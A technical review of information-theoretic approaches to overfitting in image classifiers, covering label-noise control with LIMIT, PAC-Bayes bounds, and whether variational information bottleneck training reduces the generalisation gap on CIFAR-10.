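
Weights can hold information about the images as well as the labels, and only the label part is needed to memorise labels. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, use the identity

I(w;D) = I(w;x) + I(w;y|x)

and try to limit only the last term, what the weights reveal about the labels to someone who already has the images.

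They proved that a network with little of this information must make errors on noisy training labels. Let r be the expected training error, k the number of classes and n the number of images. Then

r ≥ [H(y|x)/n − I(w;y|x)/n − H(r)] / log(k − 1),

where H(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. Suppose that 80% of MNIST labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The labels then contain 3.26 bits of noise each. If the weights hold none of it, the training error must be at least 80%. If they hold one bit per image, it can fall to 40.5%. This theorem applies to every training algorithm, so a low I(w;y|x) guarantees that a network has not memorised the noise.

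Information in the weights also limits the generalisation gap. A bound by Xu and Raginsky, which Harutyunyan and colleagues quote, gives for error rates

expected gap ≤ √[I(w;D) / 2n].

With 50,000 images, limiting the weights to 1,000 nats of information would guarantee an average gap between training and test accuracy of at most 10 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels holds at least 2.30 nats per image, so the bound is at least 107% for any number of images.

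Penalising I(w;y|x) directly is as hard as penalising I(w;D). Harutyunyan and colleagues instead control how labels enter the gradient. The method, LIMIT, trains a classifier together with an auxiliary network that sees the images but not their labels:

1. The classifier assigns probabilities to the classes for each image in a batch.
2. The auxiliary network assigns its own probabilities. The classifier's probabilities minus these give a predicted gradient for the classifier's scores.
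3. The classifier takes a training step with the predicted gradient instead of the true one.
4. The auxiliary network takes a step that brings its predicted gradients closer to the true ones, with a penalty on their size.

Suppose an annotator has labelled an image of a frog "truck", and the classifier gives frog a probability of 0.6 and truck 0.1. The true gradient is 0.6 for frog and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for truck, so an ordinary step lowers the frog score and raises the truck score. If the auxiliary network has learned to recognise frogs from other images, it might give frog 0.9 and truck 0.02. The predicted gradient is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for frog and 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 for truck, so the step raises the frog score and lowers the truck score.

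On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, a fully connected network with dropout or weight decay soon fitted more than 20% of the training labels, so it was memorising wrong ones. With LIMIT, the share fitted stayed near 20%, the proportion that were correct. In a separate comparison on the same kind of data, a four-layer convolutional network reached 97.7% test accuracy with LIMIT and 87.2% with ordinary cross-entropy.

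For CIFAR-10, Harutyunyan and colleagues used ResNet-34 with standard augmentation and tested on correctly labelled images. In uniform noise, a wrong label can be any other class. In pair noise, images from certain classes are mislabelled as a similar class, such as cats as dogs. The last column shows LIMIT with an auxiliary network that started from the best network trained with cross-entropy.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | LIMIT | LIMIT, trained start |
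|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| 20% uniform noise | 85.2% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| 40% uniform noise | 81.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| 60% uniform noise | 69.0% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 80% uniform noise | 38.8% | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| 40% pair noise | 81.8% | 84.2% | 90.0% |

LIMIT helps most at moderate levels of uniform noise. At 80% noise, LIMIT without the trained start did worse than cross-entropy. With no added noise, LIMIT gained less than a point. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs, roughly 40% of them with wrong labels. On this dataset, the best version of LIMIT reached 71.4%, compared with 68.9% for cross-entropy and 71.2% for DMI, a rival noise-resistant loss. The difference from DMI is well within the margin of error.

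It is uncertain how much of this success comes from limiting information. A variant that stays closer to the theory, by adding an approximate information penalty to the ordinary loss, improved MNIST accuracy at 80% noise only from 87.2% to 89.3%. In LIMIT itself, label information can still reach the classifier through the auxiliary network, which trains on the labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore limit the size of the predicted gradients, which they found essential for preventing memorisation. They also proved a bound on the information that passes through each step, assuming the predicted gradients contain random noise. The proof does not cover their main version of the method, which omits that noise because it trained faster and worked as well without it.

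### The log-uniform prior

The penalty used by Achille and Soatto and by Molchanov and colleagues has a mathematical flaw. It is a KL divergence from a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. The area under this curve is infinite, both near zero and in the tails, so the prior is not a probability distribution (it is an "improper" prior) and the KL divergence is infinite. Researchers drop the infinite constant and keep the part that varies.

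With Gaussian noise, the remaining penalty approaches a floor as the noise grows, and Molchanov and colleagues set that floor to zero so that a removed weight adds no penalty. The log-normal noise in Achille and Soatto's theory has no such floor. The formula −½ ln α falls from 2.30 nats when α is 0.01 to zero when α is 1 and −2.30 nats when α is 100, although mutual information cannot be negative. Neklyudov and colleagues showed that the best solution under this combination has infinite noise and retains nothing about the data. Achille and Soatto's networks fit labels at small β, so training evidently did not reach that solution.

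Neklyudov and colleagues cut the prior off at both ends, which makes it proper. If the logarithm of the noise can range over an interval of width R, a factor whose logarithm has standard deviation σ costs about

ln R − ln σ − 1.42 nats

when the noise fits well inside the interval. With their width of 20 and σ = 0.1, this is 3.9 nats. Doubling the width adds 0.69 nats. Applied to each of small AlexNet's 1.39 million parameters, that choice alone would add about 960,000 nats, eight times the information in 50,000 random labels. The constant cancels when one compares two networks of the same size, so the extra 3 nats per random label is a meaningful measurement. The total for a single network is not.

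Truncating the prior does not fix its other problems. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proved in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that combining the log-uniform prior with the data by Bayes' rule generally gives a posterior distribution over weights with infinite area, because networks with a weight near zero still assign some probability to the data. With a truncated prior, the posterior exists but depends heavily on the cut-offs. In a logistic model with one weight w and one training example, x = 1 with a positive label, restricting |w| to between e⁻⁵ and e⁵ gives an average weight of about 15. Widening the range to between e⁻¹⁰ and e¹⁰ gives about 1,100.

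Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is not approximate Bayesian inference, and that minimum description length arguments do not explain why it removes weights. They interpret it as ordinary training with a penalty. For Gaussian noise, the penalty depends only on the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance, and rises with that ratio. Penalising this ratio is reasonable and may explain why the method works well in practice. Under this interpretation, however, there is no theoretical reason to prefer β = 1, and the penalty's size no longer has a fixed meaning in nats. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) raises the same objection to the log-uniform prior and replaces it with a proper prior designed to stay consistent with Gaussian dropout.

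This criticism does not undermine the random-label results, which are observations of what happens in training. It matters more for guarantees about new images. Achille and Soatto show that a PAC-Bayes bound on test error has the same form as their loss. If the cross-entropy per image cannot exceed ln 10, the bound corresponds to a β above about 1.15, on the side of the threshold where memorising random labels does not lower that loss. But the log-uniform prior makes the KL term in the bound infinite, and they acknowledge that the bound then gives no guarantee.

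### PAC-Bayes bounds with proper priors

A PAC-Bayes bound needs a proper prior P, chosen without looking at the images used to compute the bound. Training then produces a distribution Q over weights, and the network draws new weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training images, every Q satisfies

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1),

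where kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these error rates. The true error is at most the largest rate that satisfies the inequality.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used normal distributions for P and Q. They centred P on the random starting weights, trained a fully connected network as usual, then adjusted the means and variances in Q to make the bound as small as possible. The task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. Results for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units were:

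| Labels | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Random | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 135% |

The errors are for the network with random weights. With true labels, the KL term was 0.094 nats per image, which limits the true error to at most 16.1%. Bounds for larger and deeper networks were between 17% and 22.3%. With random labels, the KL term was 39 times as large and the bound was vacuous, as it must be for a network that can only guess.

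The random-label run also shows that memorisation is hard to undo with a penalty. Dziugaite and Roy note that optimising the bound should ideally have raised the training error to nearly 50% and brought the KL term close to zero. The training error reached only 11.2%, so the network kept most of the labels it had memorised. Molchanov and colleagues' network also kept its memorised labels under a penalty that favoured an empty network.

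Bounds based on a trained network's compressed size, such as the 16.6% bound Wilson cites for CIFAR-10, are also finite. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) computes such bounds for ImageNet and describes them as "far from tight". A sharp bound would have required compressing the networks to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size the paper achieved. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks trained on structured data can be compressed much further than previously known, and argues that this alone explains much of their generalisation.

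In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with PAC-Bayes bounds as the loss. They first trained a network in the usual way on 70% of the training images and centred the prior on its weights. They then trained Q and computed the bound on the other 15,000 images. The table compares the loss that gave the tightest bounds, a loss that multiplies the KL term by 0.1, and ordinary training.

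| Layers | Bound, full KL | Test error, full KL | Bound, KL × 0.1 | Test error, KL × 0.1 | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23.8% | 21.6% | 69.7% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
| 13 | 17.6% | 15.9% | 58.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 14.8% | 55.7% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

With the full KL term, the guaranteed error is within about two points of the measured one, and accuracy is 0.2 to 2.1 points lower than with ordinary training. Weakening the penalty removes most or all of this accuracy gap but at least triples the bound. None of these networks is close to the 4.7% test error of Liu and colleagues' best ResNet-18, so the guarantees apply to networks that are much less accurate than good ones trained in the ordinary way.

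García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) derive tighter PAC-Bayes bounds in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, along with a way to train directly on bounds for the error rate. Ordinary gradient descent cannot handle the error rate because it changes in jumps. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published such bounds five years earlier.

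The small bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues depend heavily on the trained prior. On MNIST, their bound for a convolutional network was 1.6% with a trained prior and 21.7% with a prior centred on random weights. In the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, almost all the learning happened before the penalty applied. The prior's test error was 14.9%, and training Q lowered it only to 14.8%, with a KL term of about 0.0003 nats per image. Testing the first network on the 15,000 images it had not seen would guarantee an error of at most about 16%, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes bound. The KL term measures only what the network learns after the prior is fixed, so it does not limit how many of the first 35,000 labels the network has memorised.

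## Does information bottleneck training nearly remove overfitting on CIFAR-10?

The evidence offered does not show that information bottleneck training nearly removes overfitting on CIFAR-10. The paper that makes this claim cites a study of a related method, but that study's CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. The paper's own CIFAR-10 experiment compares two bottleneck methods, apparently without an unregularised network as a baseline. In later tests, bottleneck methods improved accuracy slightly, or reduced it greatly when the compression was too strong.

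### The claim

In *The Variational InfoMax Learning Objective*, Crescimanna and Graham (2020) introduce their CIFAR-10 experiment by citing Zhang and colleagues for the observation that an ordinary convolutional network without a regulariser is prone to overfit. They then write that with the VIB objective "the overfitting phenomenon essentially disappears" and accuracy is "improved drastically", citing the 2018 journal version of *Information Dropout*, by Achille and Soatto (2016).

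It is hard to nearly remove overfitting while keeping training accuracy near 100%. Without regularisers, small Inception's accuracy was 100% on the training images and about 86% on the test images. Nearly closing that gap of 14 percentage points without lowering training accuracy would require test accuracy near 100%. The gap would also close if training accuracy fell to about 86%, but the network would then be no better on new images. Even Liu and colleagues' best ResNet-18 had a gap of 4.7 points.

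### How Information Dropout works

Ordinary dropout removes each unit with the same probability, whatever the image shows. Information Dropout multiplies each activation by random noise, and the network learns how much noise to use for each activation and each image. Suppose a layer computes activations f(x) from an image x. A second set of filters computes a noise level α(x) for each activation, and the next layer receives

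z = ε f(x), where ln ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x).

With α = 0.7, an activation of 10 lands between about 5 and 20 two-thirds of the time. With α = 0.07, the range is 9.3 to 10.7, so the next layer receives a much more precise value. If ε were 0 or 2 with equal probability, the method would be ordinary dropout.

Precision adds to the loss. For a ReLU unit with a non-zero activation, the KL penalty is −ln α(x) plus a constant, so for each image the network minimises

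cross-entropy + β Σ [−ln α(x)],

where the sum covers all the noisy activations. Achille and Soatto capped α at 0.7, because too much noise hurt generalisation. The cap gives about the same noise variance as ordinary dropout at a rate of one half. The code they published for *Information Dropout* counts the penalty from this cap, so an activation with α = 0.07 adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

The ReLU formula relies on the improper log-uniform prior. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Achille and Soatto used softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, with a log-normal prior, which is proper.

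Achille and Soatto's loss has the same form as VIB's, but their CIFAR-10 network adds noise after the third and sixth of its nine convolutional layers. Alemi and colleagues add it in a single layer near the output.

The penalty also measures more than information about the image. The prior treats the activations as independent, and Achille and Soatto prove that with the best such prior the penalty equals

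I(Z;X) + TC(Z),

where TC(Z), the total correlation, measures how far the activations duplicate one another. Suppose that half of the images are light and half dark, and that two binary activations both record which. Together they carry ln 2 = 0.69 nats about the image, but the penalty is 1.39 nats because it counts the duplicate as well. A network can therefore lower the penalty by removing duplication, without discarding anything about the image.

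Values of β for this method are not comparable with those for VIB, because Achille and Soatto divide the penalty by the number of training images. With 50,000 images, the β of 3 in an example in their code amounts to 0.00006 per nat, while the best VIB setting on MNIST was 0.001. The penalty can still be substantial because it applies to so many activations. A version of their network with a quarter of the filters has 9,216 activations in its two noisy layers. If each had an α of 0.07, the penalty would add about 1.27 to the loss for every image, more than half the cross-entropy of a network that guesses.

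### Information Dropout on CIFAR-10

Achille and Soatto trained this network, All-CNN-32, for 200 epochs with different fractions of its filters and plotted the test error for different kinds of dropout. They ran a similar comparison on MNIST with fully connected networks. According to the abstract, Information Dropout achieved "comparable or better generalization performance than binary dropout". Its advantage was clearest in small networks.

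They suggest that binary dropout wastes capacity that a small network needs, while Information Dropout can reduce the noise where the network needs precision. Their measurements fit this explanation. As they removed filters, the total information passing through the noisy layers hardly changed, so each remaining unit carried more of it and received less noise. On MNIST, Information Dropout also beat a layer with constant noise of the same variance, which suggests adapting the noise matters.

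In another experiment, Achille and Soatto varied β in the quarter-width network. As β increased, test error on CIFAR-10 fell, then rose sharply once too little information reached the later layers. They attribute the fall to less overfitting. This is the closest their preprint comes to the claim in the 2020 paper, but the plot shows test error and total correlation, not training error, so it doesn't show how much of the generalisation gap remains. It does support the view that a moderate penalty helps a small network.

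Achille and Soatto also pasted MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 images and trained All-CNN-32 to classify the CIFAR-10 object. They then trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's representation. With a larger β, the second network identified the digit less accurately, while the first classified new images more accurately. The penalty had removed irrelevant information, as it was designed to do. The benefit may be smaller on ordinary CIFAR-10, where no large irrelevant object covers part of every picture.

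### A probable mix-up between two papers

Crescimanna and Graham may have been thinking of another paper by Achille and Soatto, *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, which penalises information in the weights. That paper and *Information Dropout* both appeared in journals in 2018, and both use a loss called an information bottleneck Lagrangian, controlled by a multiplier β whose natural value is about 1. The code for *Information Dropout* comes with a note referring readers to the other paper.

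The strongest sign of a mix-up is a remark about batch normalisation. Crescimanna and Graham add it to their CIFAR-10 network and cite *Information Dropout* for the observation that it makes computation more stable without really affecting the results. The preprint of *Information Dropout* mentions that the networks use batch normalisation but doesn't make this observation. It appears instead in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement*, where Achille and Soatto say of their small AlexNet that batch normalisation made training more stable but "did not significantly change the results".

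The context supports the same conclusion. Crescimanna and Graham mention Zhang and colleagues just before the claim and model their network on one from the random-label experiments. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* takes its small AlexNet from those experiments and presents its penalty as a way to prevent the overfitting they revealed. The *Information Dropout* preprint neither cites Zhang and colleagues nor trains on random labels.

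Fischer appears to have confused the same two papers. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* credits *Information Dropout* with showing that a network failed to train on "information-free" data, Fischer's term for data with random labels. That result, too, is from the paper on weights.

The mix-up is only an inference. Crescimanna and Graham cite the weight paper correctly in their introduction, so they knew both papers. They may instead have overstated the fall in test error reported in *Information Dropout*, and its journal version may include a remark on batch normalisation that the preprint lacks.

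Correcting the citation would still leave the claim unsupported. The weight paper's method is not VIB, because it does not penalise the representation of each image. With random labels, a large enough β removes overfitting, but only because training accuracy falls towards 10%, where test accuracy already was. With true labels, an intermediate β gave the lowest test error, but Achille and Soatto did not describe the improvement as drastic.

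### The 2020 experiment: VIB against VIM

Crescimanna and Graham designed their own CIFAR-10 experiment to compare VIB with a new objective, the Variational InfoMax (VIM). They used the same network for both, with four convolutional layers of 4 by 4 filters, a noisy 64-dimensional representation and a linear classifier. They plotted the test error for different values of β and of σ, the standard deviation of the distribution r(z) that the representation should match.

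Both methods did best at β = 0.001, where VIM (σ = 2.5) had a lower test error than VIB (σ = 0.5). The plot captions name only VIM and VIB, not an unregularised network, and the plots show only test error. We can therefore use them to compare the two methods, but not to tell whether either reduces overfitting. In the discussion, Crescimanna and Graham describe the VIB results on CIFAR-10 as "far from optimal", which is hard to reconcile with their introduction.

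The result is even less favourable to the claim because the two objectives differ. VIB's penalty is I(Z;X) plus the mismatch between r(z) and the distribution of Z over all images, while VIM penalises only the mismatch. Suppose that in one dimension the means for different images follow a normal distribution with variance 0.9999, and each image has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Z then has a standard normal distribution over all images. With σ = 1, the VIM penalty is zero, while VIB's is 4.6 nats, all of it information about the image. In 64 such dimensions, the representation could carry about 295 nats without adding anything to the VIM loss.

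The VIM penalty is also tiny at the best setting. Crescimanna and Graham measure the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a restricted class of functions. With the kernel they specify, this cannot exceed √2. At β = 0.001, the penalty therefore adds at most 0.0014 to the loss, which equals the cross-entropy of a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.86%. VIM, the better of the two methods, did not directly penalise information about each image, and its penalty was much smaller than the cross-entropy for most of training. An unregularised network might have done as well as either method, but testing this would require a run without the penalty.

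The effect of σ on VIB is a further reason for caution. If σ doubles, the encoder can double its means and standard deviations and the linear classifier can halve its weights, which leaves the predictions and the KL penalty unchanged. In theory, then, the choice of σ should hardly matter. Crescimanna and Graham nevertheless report a "not negligible" difference between VIB with σ = 0.5 and with σ = 2.5, measured at β = 1, a thousand times the best setting. The cause may be the starting weights, the learning rate or chance, any of which could also affect the comparison between VIB and VIM.

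On MNIST, Crescimanna and Graham did list an unregularised baseline, taken from Alemi and colleagues. VIM misclassified 1.10% of the test images, only slightly fewer than VIB's 1.13%.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck on CIFAR-10

Fischer reported the highest CIFAR-10 accuracies for a bottleneck method in this line of work, using the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) with a much stronger network, a 62-layer wide residual network. Fischer trained it for 800 epochs with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen by an automated search. Fischer trained three networks with strong compression (ρ = 0, equivalent to β = 0.5) and three with weak compression (ρ = 5, or β = 0.0067), then kept the one with the highest test accuracy from each group.

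| Compression | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, ρ = 0 | 97.51% | 93.6% | 3.9 |
| Weak, ρ = 5 | 97.06% | 91.9% | 5.2 |

Stronger compression was associated with 45 fewer errors on the standard test set (0.45 points) and about 34 fewer on the 2,000 or so images of CIFAR-10.1 (1.7 points). The improvement on CIFAR-10.1 makes it less likely that the improvement on the standard set is a quirk of its images. But with accuracies near 97%, chance alone moves each result on the standard set by about 0.3 points either way, and choosing the best of three runs by test accuracy adds to the uncertainty. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 usually changes by about 1.7 points for each point on the standard set, so a gain of 0.45 points on the standard set predicts a gain of roughly 0.8 on CIFAR-10.1. The observed gain was larger, but with so few images, the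 excess could be chance.

It is unclear how much the bottleneck contributed, because Fischer did not train the same network on CIFAR-10 without one. The closest comparison is a shallower, 28-layer wide residual network from the AutoAugment paper, which scored 0.19 points lower than the strongly compressed network. The two networks differ in depth and width as well as in loss function. A network trained with ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the layers during training, did better than both.

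Fischer also used a bidirectional version of CEB, which learns a representation of the label as well as one of the image. It trains the model to match each representation with its partner among the examples in the batch. This extra task may have affected accuracy on its own.

Even if compression caused the whole 0.45-point gain, its effect would be small compared with that of the network and the augmentation, which together brought the weakly compressed version to 97.06%. Fischer does not give the networks' training accuracy, but if they fitted their training images perfectly, stronger compression would have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 2.9 points to 2.5.

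### Random labels and a noisy representation

Fischer also ran the random-label test on bottleneck networks, though on Fashion-MNIST rather than CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks always memorised the random labels, starting after about 40 epochs. CEB and VIB networks with ρ below 6, equivalent to β above about 0.0025, had learned nothing after 100 epochs. The networks used no other regulariser, so the bottleneck must have prevented the memorisation.

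Neither loss function discourages memorisation, even though this result appears to support the claim strongly. An encoder can memorise every random label and give all images with the same label the same distribution of Z. Under CEB, the learned distribution for each label can match that distribution exactly, which makes the penalty zero. If the ten distributions are far enough apart, the cross-entropy is also close to zero, whereas a network that guesses has a loss of 2.30. Memorising therefore gives a lower loss than guessing at every value of ρ.

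The same is true of VIB at any β below 1. At ρ = 0, storing a random label in Z adds 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15 to the loss through the penalty but lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30. With a penalty on the weights, by contrast, memorisation no longer lowers the loss once β exceeds 1.

Fischer's networks must have failed to memorise because training did not find the weights that would have lowered the loss. A likely reason is that random labels give the network nothing to learn at first, so the penalty can add noise to the representation before the network has learned any labels, which makes them even harder to learn. With true labels, the shared patterns lower the cross-entropy within the first few epochs, so the representation can retain them despite the penalty. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training, and it could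 be weaker for exceptions in a mostly correct training set, where the network learns a useful representation first.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, tested whether the convolutional layers need the information penalty. They trained one set of small convolutional networks with the full VIB loss. They trained others with cross-entropy alone, froze them, and then trained a small compressor and classifier on their ten output probabilities with the information penalty. The test covered CIFAR-10, MNIST and two other image datasets, with eight penalty strengths and ten random starts for each.

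The frozen networks averaged 65.6% accuracy across the four datasets and all eight compression strengths, and the VIB networks averaged 57.3%. Most of the difference came from strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed. Under weak compression, with β at or below 0.036, the VIB networks still had a higher cross-entropy on test images and were less well calibrated than the frozen networks.

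The result suggests that a network can learn its features without any information penalty and compress them afterwards, at least at this size. If the penalty had to act on the convolutional layers to keep them from overfitting, VIB should have performed better. The result is weaker evidence about CIFAR-10 in particular, because these averages combine four datasets and the experiment measured how much compression hurt performance rather than the generalisation gap.

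Two other recent papers try to improve on VIB using CIFAR-10 with few labelled images, where overfitting should be worse. *Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality* (2025) compares ordinary training, VIB and a variant of VIB that also penalises the curvature of the representation. With 10% and 20% of the labels, the variant predicted better than either of the others. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) argues that VIB compresses everything uniformly and so suppresses subtle but useful features. Its alternative tries to separate the noise from the signal first, and the paper reports that this method overfits less to background textures on CIFAR-10 than standard networks such as ResNet-18.

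### A controlled test

VIB differs from an ordinary network in three ways: it passes the image through a narrow layer, adds noise there, and penalises the information that layer keeps about the image. Each change could affect accuracy by itself, so a fair test of the claim would add them one at a time in separate runs, with the same convolutional layers, training images and number of epochs.

| Run | What it would show |
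|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The size of the gap to be removed |
| Narrow layer, no noise | The effect of the changed design |
| Narrow layer with learned noise, β = 0 | The effect of noise that training is free to shrink |
| VIB at several values of β | The effect of the information penalty |
| Ordinary network with tuned dropout and weight decay | Whether VIB beats standard regularisers |

The researchers should do each run with and without data augmentation, because a benefit that disappears when images are cropped and flipped would matter little in practice. Repeating each run from several random starts would show how much of any difference is due to chance. They would have to choose β, the learning rate and the stopping point using held-out training images, and use the 10,000 test images only after those choices were final. CIFAR-10.1 could then serve as a second check.

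They would also have to measure training accuracy the same way as test accuracy. Suppose a VIB network correctly classifies 96% of its training images with the noise on and 100% with it off, and 88% of the test images with it off. Comparing 96% with 88% gives a gap of 8 points, but the gap is 12 when the noise is off for both. Augmentation causes the same problem if the training images are altered and the test images are not.

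If VIB nearly removed overfitting in a network like small Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy would shrink from about 14 points to perhaps one or two, and test accuracy would rise well above 86%. If test accuracy rose only to 88% and the network still fitted every training image, VIB would be a useful regulariser, comparable to random crops, but the gap would still be 12 points.

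Training on random labels at the chosen β would show whether the network can still memorise them. This test needs two runs, one starting from random weights and one from weights that have already memorised the labels. If the first network fails to learn the labels and the second retains them, the bottleneck makes memorisation hard to reach but does not cause a network to forget what it has already memorised.

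## Does a compressed representation guarantee better generalisation?

A compressed representation does not guarantee good generalisation. A network can memorise random labels and still produce a representation as compressed as the ideal one, so a valid guarantee also requires a limit on what the encoder learns from the training set. In practice, however, bottleneck networks have failed to learn random labels. Their loss does not discourage memorisation, so the failure is probably due to the way they train.

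### The case for compression

The main theoretical argument for compression comes from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, who studied in 2010 how accurately one can estimate information from a limited sample. As Fischer summarises the result, the difference between the true I(X;Z) and the value Î(X;Z) estimated from N training examples is of the order of

2^Î(X;Z) / √N,

with the information measured in bits. A representation that carries b bits behaves roughly as if it had 2ᵇ distinct values, and it takes many examples to estimate how common each value is. With 50,000 images, the expression is about 0.04 for a representation that carries only a ten-class label (3.32 bits). It reaches 1 at 7.8 bits and about 4,700 at 20 bits. Fischer concludes that networks which compress their training data should generalise better.

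The result assumes that the inputs, labels and codes come from finite lists, with probabilities estimated by counting. It limits the error in an estimate of information, not a classifier's error rate. It is also useful only for very compressed representations. The best VIB networks on MNIST had penalties of 10 to 100 bits, and the expression would be far above 1 for a representation that carried this much information.

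In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proposed a bound on the generalisation gap itself. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, give it as

gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples. If Z carries 3.32 bits, the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 1.2 percentage points with δ = 0.05.

The proposed bound cannot hold in general, because it fails for a network that has memorised random labels. If Z is the network's predicted class, it carries at most 3.32 bits, so the bound is still 1.2 points, but the actual generalisation gap is about 90 points. Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that the bound treats the encoder as if it did not depend on the training data. They credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with a counterexample in which a learned encoder overfits despite a compressed representation.

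### The same penalty for true and random labels

Each distinct image in a training set has one label, so the image determines the label even if someone chose the label at random. With ten equally common classes, the training set therefore has

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 2.30 − 0 = 2.30 nats.

With random labels, I(X;Y) is zero over all possible images, but on the training set it is 2.30 nats, the same as with true labels. The table shows what happens when the representation Z is the training label.

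| Quantity | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the training labels, I(Z;Y) | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Information about the training images, I(Z;X) | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Information beyond the label, I(Z;X\|Y) | 0 | 0 |
| IB objective at β = 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Information about the labels of new images | up to 2.30 nats | 0 |

The IB objective is 2.30(1 − β) in both cases, which is the highest possible value when β is between 0 and 1. The ideal bottleneck solution therefore fits random labels for every β in this range. The CEB objective has the same problem, because the representation contains no information about the input beyond the label in either case.

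The encoder memorises each image's label in its weights. The bottleneck penalty measures only how much each code reveals about its image, so it does not count the information stored in the weights.

A further difficulty, which Kolchinsky and colleagues analysed in 2019, arises when the images fully determine the labels. The best possible I(Z;Y) then equals I(Z;X) up to 2.30 nats. If both equal t nats, the objective is (1 − β)t, which is largest at t = 2.30 when β is below 1 and at t = 0 when β is above 1. At β = 1, all values of t tie.

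The solutions between these extremes need not involve interesting compression either. An encoder that randomly outputs the correct label or a blank, with equal probability, has t = 1.15 nats. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) describe this as a trivial interpolation between two valid solutions. The exact objective therefore cannot explain why accuracy changes gradually with β in some VIB experiments.

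### A bound that includes the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues first prove a bound for an encoder chosen without the training set, such as one trained on other images. The generalisation gap is then at most roughly

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n].

This improves on the 2019 proposal because the information no longer appears as an exponent and the network is no longer penalised for information about the label.

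The rate leaves out factors that stay roughly constant as n grows but can be large. Suppose there are 2.5 billion equally likely images, each with a permanent label chosen at random, and a fixed encoder gives every image its own code. Then I(X;Z|Y) is about 19 nats, and the expression gives 2% for 50,000 training images. But a classifier on top of this encoder can memorise all 50,000 labels and guess the rest, which produces a gap of 90 points. The omitted factors must be large enough to raise the bound from 2% to at least 90%, so the bound is weaker than the simple expression suggests.

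For an encoder learned from the training set, the main theorem adds the information that the encoder contains about that set. The bound becomes roughly

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set) + 1) / n],

and one can use whichever layer gives the smallest value. For the network that memorised random labels, the new term is at least 115,000 nats if the encoder includes all the layers. The expression is then about 1.5, so it no longer wrongly guarantees a small gap.

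An earlier layer may contain less information about the training set, but it usually keeps more detail about each image. Kawaguchi and colleagues observed this trade-off in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They conclude that limiting the information in a representation is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one.

They also tested which quantities predict the generalisation gap. They trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the design, weight decay, batch size, training sample and random seed. The table shows each quantity's correlation with the gap in loss, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the networks.

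| Quantity | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus information in the encoder, smallest over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined measure predicted the generalisation gap best, as the theorem suggests, although the average information in the representation ranked the networks almost as well. The networks were deterministic, so the researchers had to assume some noise in the activations to get finite values. When they chose the noise differently, the measures predicted the gap less well, but the combined measure still did best.

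These are correlations between networks trained without an information penalty. Weight decay, for example, could reduce both the information in the representation and the generalisation gap without one causing the other. The networks also did not differ in how random their labels were, and information in the representation should fail most clearly to predict the gap when label randomness varies.

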